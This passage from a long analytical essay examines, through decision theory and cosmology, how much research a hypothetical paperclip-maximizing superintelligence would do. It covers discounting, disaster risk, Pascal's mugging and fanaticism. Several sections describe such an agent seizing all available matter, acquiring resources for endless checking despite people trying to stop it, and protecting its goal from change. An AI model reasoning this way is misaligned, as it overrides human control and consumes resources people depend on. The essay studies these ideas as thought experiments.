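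This allows more research than the first version of the stopping rule. If the shortfall halves every year, research is now worth the delay for 45 years instead of 31. If it falls as 1/*t*, research is worth the delay for about 7 million years instead of 50,000. Each year of delay now loses 1/20,000 as much, but the research lasts only about 140 times as long, the same square-root pattern as in the testing of two methods. Even 7 million years is less than a ten-millionth of the time the paperclips would exist.

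An agent that valued only the number of paperclips, not how long they lasted, would lose even less by waiting. It would stop researching when its laboratories used up more matter than their discoveries saved.

The agent might put off some of its research, because Landauer's limit falls with temperature and the universe is getting colder. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the radiation that fills space could be a trillionth as warm as it is now, so the same energy might allow a trillion times as much computing. Other researchers have questioned this strategy, and hardware may never work reliably at such temperatures. Waiting would help only with calculations too large to do sooner, but if there are any, the agent might do little research for a very long time and then a great deal.

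### As the matter runs out

The agent's horizon barely shrinks at first. Even if its probes travel at almost the speed of light, after a billion years they will have reached only about 0.02 percent of the galaxies they can ever reach, so a discovery made by then can help with nearly all of them. Later discoveries are worth less because less matter remains to be made into paperclips.

Research therefore ends before production does. With a shortfall of 1 percent, a study that uses up a tonne of matter can't make up for that loss once less than about 100 tonnes are left.

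Research can stop being worthwhile much earlier than this if the laboratories use a lot of matter. Suppose the agent starts with 10⁵⁰ kilograms of matter and converts it at a steady rate over a billion years. Its shortfall falls as 1/(2*t*), and its laboratories use up as much matter as 25 Suns every year. Each discovery helps only with the matter that is left, so research stops being worthwhile after about 618 million years, when 38 percent of the matter is still unconverted. By then, the laboratories have used less than a billionth of the total. If each discovery could help with all 10⁵⁰ kilograms, research would remain worthwhile for the full billion years.

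Matter that existing methods can't use is an exception. The agent could turn every atom of hydrogen into paperclips and still have all its dark matter. Finding a way to use the dark matter would be as valuable as ever, so research on it could continue after research on furnaces had stopped.

Distance also makes a discovery less valuable, because the agent can't share it with everyone. A signal that leaves home 10 billion years from now can reach only about a fifth of the galaxies that one sent today could. In about 150 billion years, signals from home will be able to reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the cluster that includes ours, and other groups will be isolated too.

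Reports sent back to the home galaxy are cut off even sooner. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilization expands faster than about 26 percent of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupies can never reach its home galaxy. At nearly the speed of light, this is true of seven-eighths of the volume. Olson notes that a superintelligence that cared only about its home would gain nothing by settling such places. A paperclip maximizer would still settle them to make paperclips, but research done there could never improve the factories at home.

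An isolated group would have to repeat research that others had already done, or manage without it. If a discovery could benefit only 55 galaxies instead of 20 billion, the smallest improvement worth looking for would be about 400 million times as large. The agent therefore has good reason to do most of its research early, while one laboratory can still serve nearly every group.

### If the agent discounts the future

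An agent that gave each year's paperclips 1 percent less weight than the previous year's would do far less research before starting production than the standard paperclip maximizer. A year's delay would lose 1 percent of the plan's value, so each year of research would have to raise output by more than 1 percent to be worthwhile. If the shortfall halved every year, research would stop being worth the delay after 5 years instead of 31. If it fell as 1/*t*, that would happen in the seventh year instead of after 50,000 years. Even with a discount of one part in a billion per year, delaying the launch would lose about six times as much value as the loss of galaxies alone.

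Discounting also shortens the effective time horizon for research. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a lasting improvement to steady production is worth only about as much as a century of its undiscounted benefits, even if the factories will run for a billion years. To justify the same use of resources, a project would have to offer a gain about ten million times as large as it would without discounting.

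An agent that discounts the future could keep doing research long after the beginning. Bostrom points out that such an agent would still keep expanding, because it discounts the resources needed to launch a probe in 100 million years by the same factor as the resources that probe will gather. The same is true of an experiment it will run then. The agent would keep running experiments whose benefits outweighed the resources they used within a century or so, for as long as it could find any, but would never begin experiments that took much longer to do so.

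## Research against rare dangers and the agent's own mistakes

If research lowers an agent's chance of losing everything from 2 percent to 1 percent, the agent can expect about 1 percent more paperclips, as much as it might gain from a better way of turning hydrogen into iron. This might keep research going long after the factories were nearly perfect, because there is always another unlikely disaster to prepare for.

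The value of such research is the product of three numbers:

value = probability of the disaster × share of output it would destroy × fraction of the risk that research removes

Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, and a research project would halve it. The project is worth 10⁻⁹ × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of all output, which is half a galaxy out of a billion. Each year of delay in launching its probes loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that output, so the agent should be willing to wait up to two and a half years for the result.

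As with the shortfall, the total danger limits how much research is worthwhile. If all the dangers together give the agent a 1 percent chance of ruin, it should never spend more than about a hundredth of its resources on removing them, and should spend less as it becomes safer.

### How many dangers are worth studying

Suppose the agent ranks every disaster it can think of from the most likely to the least, and the *k*-th has a probability of about 1/*k*². Each would destroy an amount *L* of output, and each takes an amount *c* of matter to study. If a study removes most of the risk, the *k*-th disaster is worth studying when *L*/*k*² is greater than *c*, which means that the agent should study about

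√(*L*/*c*)

disasters and ignore the rest.

If *L* is 10⁵⁰ kilograms, or everything in a billion galaxies, and *c* is 10³⁰ kilograms, or about half the mass of the Sun, then *L*/*c* is 10²⁰ and the agent should study about ten billion disasters. At one a second, this would take about 317 years. The list is long but finite, and all the studies together use only a tenth of one galaxy. As with testing two methods, a longer horizon means more research in total but a smaller share of resources spent on it.

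The share would be larger if the probabilities fell more slowly. If they fell as 1/*k*¹·¹, the agent would study about 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ disasters and use 0.1 to 2 percent of its matter, depending on how likely the first few disasters were. The probabilities can't fall much more slowly than that forever, because if they fell only as 1/*k* they would add up to infinity.

These figures are probably too high, because one precaution often covers many disasters. An agent that keeps copies of its designs in several galaxies protects them against fires, supernovae and sabotage without studying any of these in detail. The figures are also based on the assumption that research can change the outcome, which is true of only some dangers.

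### A flaw copied into every machine

An agent that builds the same factory in a billion galaxies repeats any mistake in the design in every one of them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give examples of widely copied errors from computing. An arithmetic error in Intel's Pentium chip, discovered in the 1990s, affected three to five million processors. A search routine in the standard libraries of the Java programming language contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it, because the bug appeared only in searches of very large lists.

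A paperclip maximizer has no preference for using many different designs over one to guard against fatal flaws, because its score is linear in the number of paperclips. If every design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal flaw, the agent expects to lose a thousandth of its output whether it uses one design or a thousand. Most people would still prefer the thousand designs, to avoid any chance of losing everything.

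Time to react is more useful to the agent. It can run a few factories first, under harsher conditions than the rest will face, and correct the design before copying it. Even a million years of watching test factories would lose far less output than the thousandth it might save.

This kind of research can change the outcome, since the agent can repair a flaw once it knows about it. The research also comes to an end, because a design that has run for a billion years in a billion galaxies has few undiscovered problems left unless the agent changes it. Any change may introduce new flaws, which gives the agent another reason to leave a nearly perfect factory alone.

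### Dangers from space

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, list several ways in which a planet might be destroyed, including asteroids, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and extremely powerful flashes of radiation. (They also list a hostile race of space-colonizing robots, which the agent can treat as one more entry to prepare for.)

A single supernova is a trivial loss to an agent spread over a billion galaxies. But if supernovae would otherwise destroy one in a million of its factories, preventing this would save the equivalent of a thousand galaxies, and the agent has to find a way to do it only once. It might take massive stars apart before they explode, which it would want to do anyway for their hydrogen. Astronomers already know fairly well how often impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts occur, so most of the remaining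 work is engineering.

Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the Earth's survival for more than four billion years is weak evidence that dangers nobody has observed are rare. Nobody lives on a destroyed planet, so all observers will find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are.

They rely instead on when the Earth formed. If disasters often sterilized whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They conclude that such disasters strike a given planet at most about once in a billion years. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that the analysis contains a fundamental error and relies on an assumption implausible for most of the listed dangers.

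Even if the bound is correct, it is much more reassuring to people than to a paperclip maximizer. At one disaster every billion years, a planet has only a one-in-a-million chance of being hit in the next thousand years, but its chance of surviving the next ten billion years is about one in 22,000. The agent therefore has much more reason than we do to find out the true rate, provided it could act on the answer.

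### The decay of the vacuum

One danger on Tegmark and Bostrom's list may be impossible to prevent. Empty space might be metastable, meaning that it is not in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a small region could fall into a lower state and form a bubble that would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. There would be practically no warning, because light from the bubble would arrive only just before the bubble did.

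According to the Standard Model, the chance of this is extremely small. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues, 2024) calculates about 10⁻⁸⁷¹ bubbles per billion years in a cube of space about three billion light-years across. It corrects a mistake in earlier work, which had put the number at 10⁻⁸⁷⁷. The corrected rate is a million times higher but still too low to change anything a paperclip maximizer would do.

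The vacuum may not be metastable. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) explains that the answer depends on how physicists determine the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. It also depends on whether the Standard Model still holds at energies far beyond any experiment.

*Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* argues for a much higher rate, at least about 1 in 96 billion per year. Its argument is that random fluctuations of empty space would produce infinitely many observations if the universe lasted too long, and a sound theory shouldn't predict this. The premise is controversial, but decay at that rate would be a sizeable danger that nobody could avert.

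Research into preventing such a decay would be worth nothing, but knowing the rate would still be useful, because a danger that the agent can't avert gives it a reason to do less research. Its paperclips would last 96 billion years on average instead of 100 trillion, so each year of delay in making them would lose about a thousand times as much. If the shortfall fell as 1/*t*, research would then be worth the delay for about 220,000 years instead of 7 million.

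The agent might also cause vacuum decay itself. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 20 physicists, most of whom had published on the subject. On average, they gave a 45.6 percent chance that the vacuum is metastable and an 18.8 percent chance that, if it is, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay.

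The answers behind the second average were sharply divided. Eleven of the 20 physicists answered zero, many because they thought the hot early universe, or some natural event since, would already have triggered any decay that could be triggered. Five answered 90 percent or more because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. The methods they suggested included giant particle accelerators and artificial black holes. Only 20 of the 105 physicists invited took part, and Stone and colleagues don't present the answers as representative.

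This matters to an agent considering enormous accelerators to find a use for dark matter. If an accelerator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of multiplying the agent's output by six, the agent should not switch it on when the chance of destroying everything is more than about half a percent. It would do better to start with the safer research that the physicists recommended, such as developing theories beyond the Standard Model, measuring the Higgs boson more precisely and studying similar transitions in liquid helium. Unlike the agents that have to try everything, it can also decide never to run the experiment.

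### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

The agent's estimates of these dangers could themselves be mistaken. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

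Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in a million, so the real risk is a thousand times what the report claims. A flaw rate of one in a thousand isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten papers in a thousand would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Papers can also contain serious mistakes without being retracted.

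So when an agent calculates that a danger is negligible, checking the calculation may be worth far more than reducing the danger itself. In this example, suppose a second, independent argument also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. It would almost always expose a mistake in the first. If the agent could then avert the catastrophe, the second argument would remove nearly all of the one-in-a-million risk, and so be worth about 5,000 years of delay. A third independent argument would be worth about five years, and a fourth less than two days.

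Independent checks are hard to achieve, however. A billion copies of one mind checking the same calculation may all miss the same mistake. After the first few checks, the agent would gain more from an argument with different assumptions, or from a mind built differently, than from repeating the same check. This could keep it doing unusual research for some time, including research into how it reasons.

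The agent might have misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, and that mistake could affect everything it makes. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that its standard design didn't qualify, settling the question would be worth up to a million galaxies. The agent should think very carefully about the definition before it starts mass production, but it would have little reason to keep thinking about it for the next billion years.

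### Plans, alarms and spare parts

In the long run, an agent stays safe mostly through readiness rather than research, much as a city fire department studies fires to some extent but mostly keeps engines ready and waits for alarms. Once the agent has worked out what to do about ten billion possible disasters, it can store the plans and look them up when needed. If each plan took up a gram of memory, storing a full set for each of a billion galaxies would require about the mass of an asteroid 20 kilometers across.

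Monitoring can continue for as long as the factories run. If a sensor checks a furnace every second for a trillion years, nearly all of its measurements will confirm what the agent already knows, but the sensor is still useful because one of them might not. The agent could stop doing research and turn its laboratories into paperclips, while keeping the instructions for rebuilding them in case an alarm ever went off for a reason it didn't understand.

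Backup systems and defenses could take up much more matter than plans or sensors. Bostrom notes that they could easily take up more than a planet. He imagines a superintelligence that cares only about a small region around its home. It might keep strengthening its safeguards indefinitely, even though each addition helped much less than the last, because it would have little other use for the rest of the universe. A paperclip maximizer could turn that matter into paperclips, so it should add another layer of defense only if the layer would save more paperclips than the same matter could make.

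### Dangers nobody has thought of

The agent can't list every danger. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this kind of ignorance can dominate every other consideration. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he roughly estimated that, if people respond only gradually, warming within about two centuries has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 10°C and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 20°C. The paper's central result, his "dismal theorem", concerns the consequences of having to estimate such probabilities from limited evidence.

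Suppose the size of future shocks to the economy follows a bell curve, which gives extreme events a tiny probability. Someone who doesn't know how wide the curve is has to average over all the possible widths, and some of these make extreme events much more likely. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, this time of disasters instead of discoveries. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount gets rid of it.

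Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and that its value grows without limit as they approach having nothing. In his model, as disasters get worse, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than their probability falls. The expected value of setting aside one more certain dollar for the future is therefore infinite. If this applied to a paperclip maximizer, it might never have done enough research into possible catastrophes.

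Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the theorem's critics into three groups. Some point out that if the first dollar set aside is infinitely valuable, that only means people should set aside something, and the best amount may still be modest. Millner replies that this assumes people can move wealth into the future with certainty, which is doubtful if a catastrophe might destroy it. Others question the fat tail, because a different way of representing ignorance would make it thin and because the oceans limit how fast the planet can warm. Millner thinks the theorem can be restated to avoid these objections too, because any chance of total ruin is enough to give the same result if people are sufficiently averse to risk.

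Millner finds the third group, who object to the assumption that ruin is infinitely bad, more convincing. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, catastrophes with a small enough probability no longer determine which policy is best. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem in three climate economics models. Two didn't support it, and the third did when it gave the distant future nearly as much weight as the present.

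A paperclip maximizer gives the distant future full weight, but the theorem still doesn't apply to it, because its score is linear. Weitzman thought it arbitrary to put a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, but the agent's limit isn't arbitrary, because it can't have fewer than zero paperclips. The most it can lose from an unknown danger is the danger's probability times everything it would otherwise have made. (There is no such protection on the other side, where a tiny chance of unlimited gain might still dominate its plans.)

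Weitzman's point about limited evidence applies to the agent, though more to some dangers than to others. After a billion years in a billion galaxies without a certain kind of local accident, the agent could be confident that its rate was below about 10⁻¹⁸ per galaxy per year. It would know much less about the rate of disasters that destroy everything at once, because it would have only a billion years of evidence about them and, as Tegmark and Bostrom explain, its own survival would be weak evidence that they are rare.

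The unknown dangers that remained would therefore mostly be of the second kind. If the agent thought these dangers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying everything, eliminating them would be worth a million galaxies. But it couldn't use a million galaxies productively without something to investigate. It could look for new kinds of danger by following up observations that didn't fit its theories, but such observations would become rarer as its theories improved. Research could then taper off even though the danger remained.

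### Checking the paperclips again

The agent might also doubt that it has succeeded. Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. It could then run a second set of tests in case it had made a mistake in the first, and then a third. Each set improves its chances less than the one before, but if nothing else would improve them more, the AI keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

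In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom makes the same point about an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be completely sure that it made them, because it might have hallucinated doing so or its memories might be false. So giving an AI a modest goal may not keep its actions modest.

Some writers call this the over-verification problem, and suggest giving the AI a deadline as well as a target. An AI that wants to make a million paperclips today gains nothing by checking them tomorrow. Asking for them "as soon as possible" doesn't have the same effect, because the AI can finish quickly and then check forever. A yearly quota might work better. After thousands of recounts, the AI would be less likely to have miscounted this year's paperclips than to have something go wrong with next year's, such as people trying to stop it. Turning the Earth into counting machines would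 make people more likely to try.

Most of this checking would be repetition rather than research, since the AI would learn nothing new about the world from its ten-thousandth count of 32 paperclips. But repetition is a poor way to deal with the doubts Bostrom describes, because if the AI's sensors or memory are faulty, they will probably be just as faulty at the next count. It would learn more by inventing a different kind of instrument or by studying how minds like its own go wrong. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation, which would give it another hard question to study. An AI that wanted only 32 paperclips could therefore end up spending nearly all its resources on research, because it had no other use for them.

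An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can always make more of them with the matter it would use for checks. Suppose it has just made a trillion paperclips, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the whole batch has a fault the AI could still fix. Each check uses as much matter as 100 paperclips and misses a fault one time in a thousand. On average, the first check would save about a billion paperclips, the second about a million and the third about a thousand. The fourth would save only one, so the AI makes 100 more paperclips instead.

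The same difference determines how many possible disasters each AI studies. For the AI that wants 32 paperclips, studying one more takes nothing away from its goal, so *c* is effectively zero, √(*L*/*c*) is infinite, and there is always another disaster worth studying. The maximizer eventually stops, because every study uses matter that could have become paperclips.

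## Goals and payoffs for which research never ends

The arguments for a taper rely on a limit to how many paperclips the agent can make. A kilogram of hydrogen yields at most 991 grams of iron, so an agent that already gets 990 has little to gain from more research. But the agent can't be certain that physics imposes any limit. If it assigns even a tiny probability to unlimited output, it might have reason to spend nearly all its resources on research.

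### An unlimited prize

Suppose research has a probability *q* of multiplying the agent's output by *m*. If the agent has to spend a fraction *f* of its resources to find out, the research is worthwhile as long as

*f* < *q*(*m* − 1) / (1 + *q*(*m* − 1))

The gain from dark matter is finite, with an *m* of about 6, so a small chance of using it justifies spending only a small share of the agent's resources. But if *q* is one in a trillion and *m* is 10¹⁵, the agent should be willing to spend up to 99.9 percent of its resources. This share approaches 100 percent as *m* increases, for any fixed *q* above zero.

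An unlimited payoff would have to come from very speculative physics. Since the 1980s, physicists have discussed whether somebody could create a new universe in a laboratory. The new universe would soon separate from ours, so the agent would have to arrange in advance for paperclips to appear there. The agent might also hope for a process that creates matter without using anything up.

Such a prize also changes when the agent should give up. Suppose each attempt uses a million-billionth of the agent's remaining resources. By Laplace's rule, if a success would improve production by one part in a million, the agent could give up on oddities after about a billion failures. If a success would instead multiply production by a million, it should continue until about 10²¹ failures, but it would run out of atoms before making a thousandth of that many attempts.

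This is the best case for endless research. It requires only that the agent never rule out a large enough discovery, whether or not the agent discovers anything.

### Pascal's mugging

An agent that reasons in this way is easy to exploit. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. In Yudkowsky's notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number, 3^^^^3, is far larger still, but he can describe it in a few symbols.

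For Solomonoff's ideal predictor, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's initial probability, but a few extra bits can describe an incomparably larger number, so the stakes can rise much faster than the probability falls. Most people would laugh at the stranger, but an AI that did the calculation strictly would let such possibilities decide everything it did, unless they happened to cancel out exactly.

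*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this. He therefore expects to gain 100 days for the loss of one, and hands over the wallet.

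In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal values each extra day of happy life as much as the last, doesn't discount the future and isn't averse to risk. The standard paperclip maximizer has the same attitude to paperclips. It doesn't need a mugger to make it an offer, because it can itself think of theories under which it could make vast numbers of paperclips.

### When the expected number of paperclips is infinite

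Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, found a deeper problem for an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence. The agent evaluates an action by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. De Blanc proved that, if a computer can calculate the utilities, this sum settles on a finite value only if utility is bounded, meaning that it has both an upper and a lower limit.

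The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver problem. Put all programs in a list, and let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* prints before stopping. *B*(*n*) exceeds any function that a computer can calculate for infinitely many *n*. For each program that prints a larger number than all those before it, there is a possible world with at least that many paperclips. The probabilities of these worlds shrink no faster than some computable function, so for infinitely many of them, the number of paperclips times the probability is at least 1. The sum that defines the expected number of paperclips therefore does not converge.

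De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and learn as they go. If such an agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. A paperclip maximizer can't have fewer than zero paperclips, so the expected utility of each of its policies would be infinite.

This weakens the case for endless research as much as the case for tapering it off. Researching forever would have infinite expected value, but so would making paperclips immediately or doing nothing. The agent would need another rule to choose among them.

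The theorem assumes that utility depends on what the agent perceives, while a paperclip maximizer's utility depends on how many paperclips exist. De Blanc says the result might not apply to such goals, although the argument may extend to some of them. A world with an absurdly large number of paperclips is about as easy to describe as a world in which the agent sees that number, so the problem probably remains.

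### Recklessness and timidity

One possible rule is to prefer whichever plan has the best chance of an infinite payoff. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to let tiny probabilities matter so much.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. He then offers 100 years at a slightly lower chance, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

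Each exchange seems sensible, but making all of them seems crazy. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are three ways to respond. You can be "timid" and refuse some exchange however large the prize. You can be "reckless" and give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Or you can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. A paperclip maximizer with a linear score is reckless in this sense.

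Recklessness leads to what they call infinity obsession, which means the agent would give up any finite number of paperclips for any chance of infinitely many. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge finite number of paperclips is better than a billion galaxies' worth for certain, then the same chance of infinitely many must be better too. The same argument works for any probability and any finite number of paperclips.

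A reckless agent might never be content with what it has discovered, even if no payoff is infinite. Suppose a research project has a 1/2 chance of finding a method worth two extra galaxies of paperclips, a 1/4 chance of finding one worth four, a 1/8 chance of finding one worth eight, and so on without end. In this version of the St. Petersburg gamble, every possible gain is finite but the expected gain is infinite. So whatever method the agent found, it would give it up to run the project again.

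Timidity also has odd consequences. If an agent values each extra paperclip less the more there are, whether it should build a factory could depend on how many paperclips already exist in a galaxy it can never affect. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of dependence implausible in ethics, where it would mean that helping people matters less if life went well elsewhere long ago.

In "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022), Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls "fanaticism". He argues, using the example of the ancient Indus Valley, that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a safe option now while knowing that they would prefer the risky one whatever they learned about how well people lived there. Russell replies in "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism" (2021) that neither this argument nor another about distant places is persuasive as it stands, because the general principles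 behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism itself. He thinks narrower versions of the arguments can be rescued.

This debate is about what we should value, and it can't make a paperclip maximizer timid. It does show that the agent's willingness to research forever would be part of a problem that would affect all its decisions.

### Wine that always improves

Even without long shots, research might go on forever if the agent's methods reliably kept improving. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Most good wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. The puzzle is when to drink it. Whichever day you choose, waiting another day would have been better, but if you always wait, you never drink it.

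An agent whose returns to research never leveled off would face the same choice with its hydrogen. Each year it would expect to be able to build a better factory the next year, so it would keep improving its methods without ever using the hydrogen to make paperclips.

This can happen even when the payoff is limited. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*. The reward is always less than 1, but waiting one more step always increases it, so the agent has no best policy. It does have many good ones, since pressing at step 1,000 gets 99.9 percent of the upper limit. Waiting forever gets nothing, so a sensible agent would pick a late step and press the button then.

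The puzzle also requires that the agent lose almost nothing by waiting. Suppose it loses one five-billionth of its remaining galaxies each year until it launches its probes. If its yield rose in proportion to its years of research, the yield would have no limit, but each year would add a smaller percentage than the one before, and the agent should stop waiting after 5 billion years. It should wait forever only if research kept doubling the yield at least every 3.5 billion years or so.

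### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox concerns an agent that gains nothing by waiting but waits anyway. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proof that the button will be pressed later, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

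The agent trusts its future self too much. At each step, it leaves the work for a later step, so the work never gets done. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that this can't happen in a finite universe, because at the last step the agent has no future self to rely on.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the problem is hard to remove from an agent that acts only on formal proofs. If the agent can't trust the proofs of a future version that uses the same logic, it will press the button, but it also can't approve obviously safe changes to its own program. If it can fully trust them, its logic becomes inconsistent. They describe partial solutions, one of which discounts later rewards.

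A paperclip maximizer might put off production in this way if it counted paperclips regardless of how long they lasted and lost nothing by waiting. If it instead counted the seconds each paperclip existed, it would have a reason to start making them.

### Possible ways out

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function. If the agent's score can't exceed 1, a one-in-a-trillion chance can never be worth more than a trillionth, and the agent's expected values are all finite. But the button example shows that a bound isn't enough to make the agent stop waiting. Wyeth and Hutter also require utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the score. They prove that an agent with such a utility function always has a best policy.

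A designer could build an agent this way, but a linear paperclip maximizer would have no reason to change itself into one. It would expect the new version to pass up chances of enormous numbers of paperclips.

Physics might limit the agent's score instead. A commenter on *introduction to expected value fanaticism* doubts that St. Petersburg gambles exist when the payoffs are numbers of physical objects, which would include paperclips. De Blanc's problem would disappear if the agent could be certain of this, but an agent that gives some probability to every computable world can't be.

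The agent could also ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. But its choices would then depend on how it divides up the possibilities. Suppose it ignores anything less likely than one in a billion. If it considers 100 research projects separately, each with a one-in-10-billion chance of an unlimited prize, it will ignore them all. If it considers them as one program, the chance is about one in 100 million, and it will spend almost everything on them. It would also ignore dangers just below the threshold, even ones it could easily remove. Beckstead and Thomas add that the agent would still accept a wild gamble if the chance of winning was slightly above the threshold.

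Instead of ignoring such possibilities, the agent could give them probabilities so low that even the largest prize wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky (2013) objects in *Pascal's Muggle* that the agent would then have to disbelieve in them even after seeing overwhelming evidence. Such low probabilities would stop research into unlimited output even if unlimited output were possible, because no experiment could change the agent's mind.

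A finite horizon solves the wine puzzle, because you can drink the bottle on the last day. It ensures that research ends, but not that research tapers off, since the agent might study until the last moment and then convert everything into paperclips at once. It also doesn't rule out unlimited payoffs, unless there is a limit to how many paperclips the agent can make in the time available. And if the agent thinks there is any chance that its horizon is infinite, the original problem returns.

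The most useful reply is that information has no value when no result could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent thinks there may be another universe full of free matter, but no experiment could show whether it exists and the agent could never reach it. Research into that universe is worth nothing, however much matter it might contain.

The agent might still act on some hopes that can't be tested. Pascal paid the mugger without investigating his claim. Similarly, an agent obsessed with an infinite payoff might waste its resources on arranging stars in a pattern, rather than on research, because one strange theory gave that a slightly better chance of success than anything else.

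This reply doesn't cover hopes that an experiment could provide evidence for. If a larger accelerator had even a minute chance of revealing how to make new universes, an agent with an unbounded linear score would have a reason to build it, and then to build an even larger one. I don't think any of these replies would make research taper off for such an agent without changing its goal, restricting the possibilities it considers or altering how it weighs probabilities.

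### Other goals

The agent's goal affects how long its research continues, even if physics does limit what it can make:

| Goal | What research is for | Whether research tapers |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Making more from the same matter | Yes, if output has a known limit |
| A fixed number of paperclips | Making sure that the number is right | Perhaps not, because spare resources have no other use |
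| The most beautiful paperclips possible | Finding out what they look like | Yes, if beauty has a maximum that the agent can approach |
| Knowledge | Its own sake | No, though discoveries may become rarer |

An agent with a fixed quota would stop checking its paperclips if it also cared slightly about using few resources.

An agent that wanted beautiful paperclips might recognize beauty without being able to define it, so it would have to try many designs. As with the cheesecake recipes, the share of its resources spent on trials would depend on whether beauty had a maximum or rare designs kept turning out far more beautiful than all earlier ones. If the agent wanted variety for its own sake, it would never settle on one design, because a second copy of the best paperclip would be worth less than the first.

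An agent that wants knowledge would use industry to serve science rather than the other way around, mining and manufacturing only to build telescopes, laboratories and computers. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has designed theoretical agents of this kind, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as exploring out of an intrinsic desire for surprise.

Even these agents might run short of discoveries, because Solomonoff's bound implies that surprises must become rarer or smaller if a short program describes the world. The agent would continue to spend everything on research because it wanted nothing else. (If it valued any kind of surprise, it might spend eternity watching random noise.)

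### Would the goal stay fixed?

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that a self-improving intelligence would come to value intelligence for its own sake. In "Against Orthogonality" (2013), he argues that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that pursues any other goal. If he is right, an agent that started out wanting paperclips would either change its goal or lose to one that wanted only to become more intelligent.

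His argument from competition applies only weakly to an agent without rivals. Such an agent could stop improving its mind once further improvement no longer helped production, and no one would overtake it. It would also have a reason to protect its goal.

Engineers could build a mind devoted to paperclips even if Land is right that one could never have arisen by itself. They could combine an accurate model of the world with a powerful method of searching for plans, and give the search a simple goal, with intelligence only a means to it. With enough hardware, the system might be extremely capable, even if no such system would have chosen that goal for itself. Nobody has shown that this combination is impossible.

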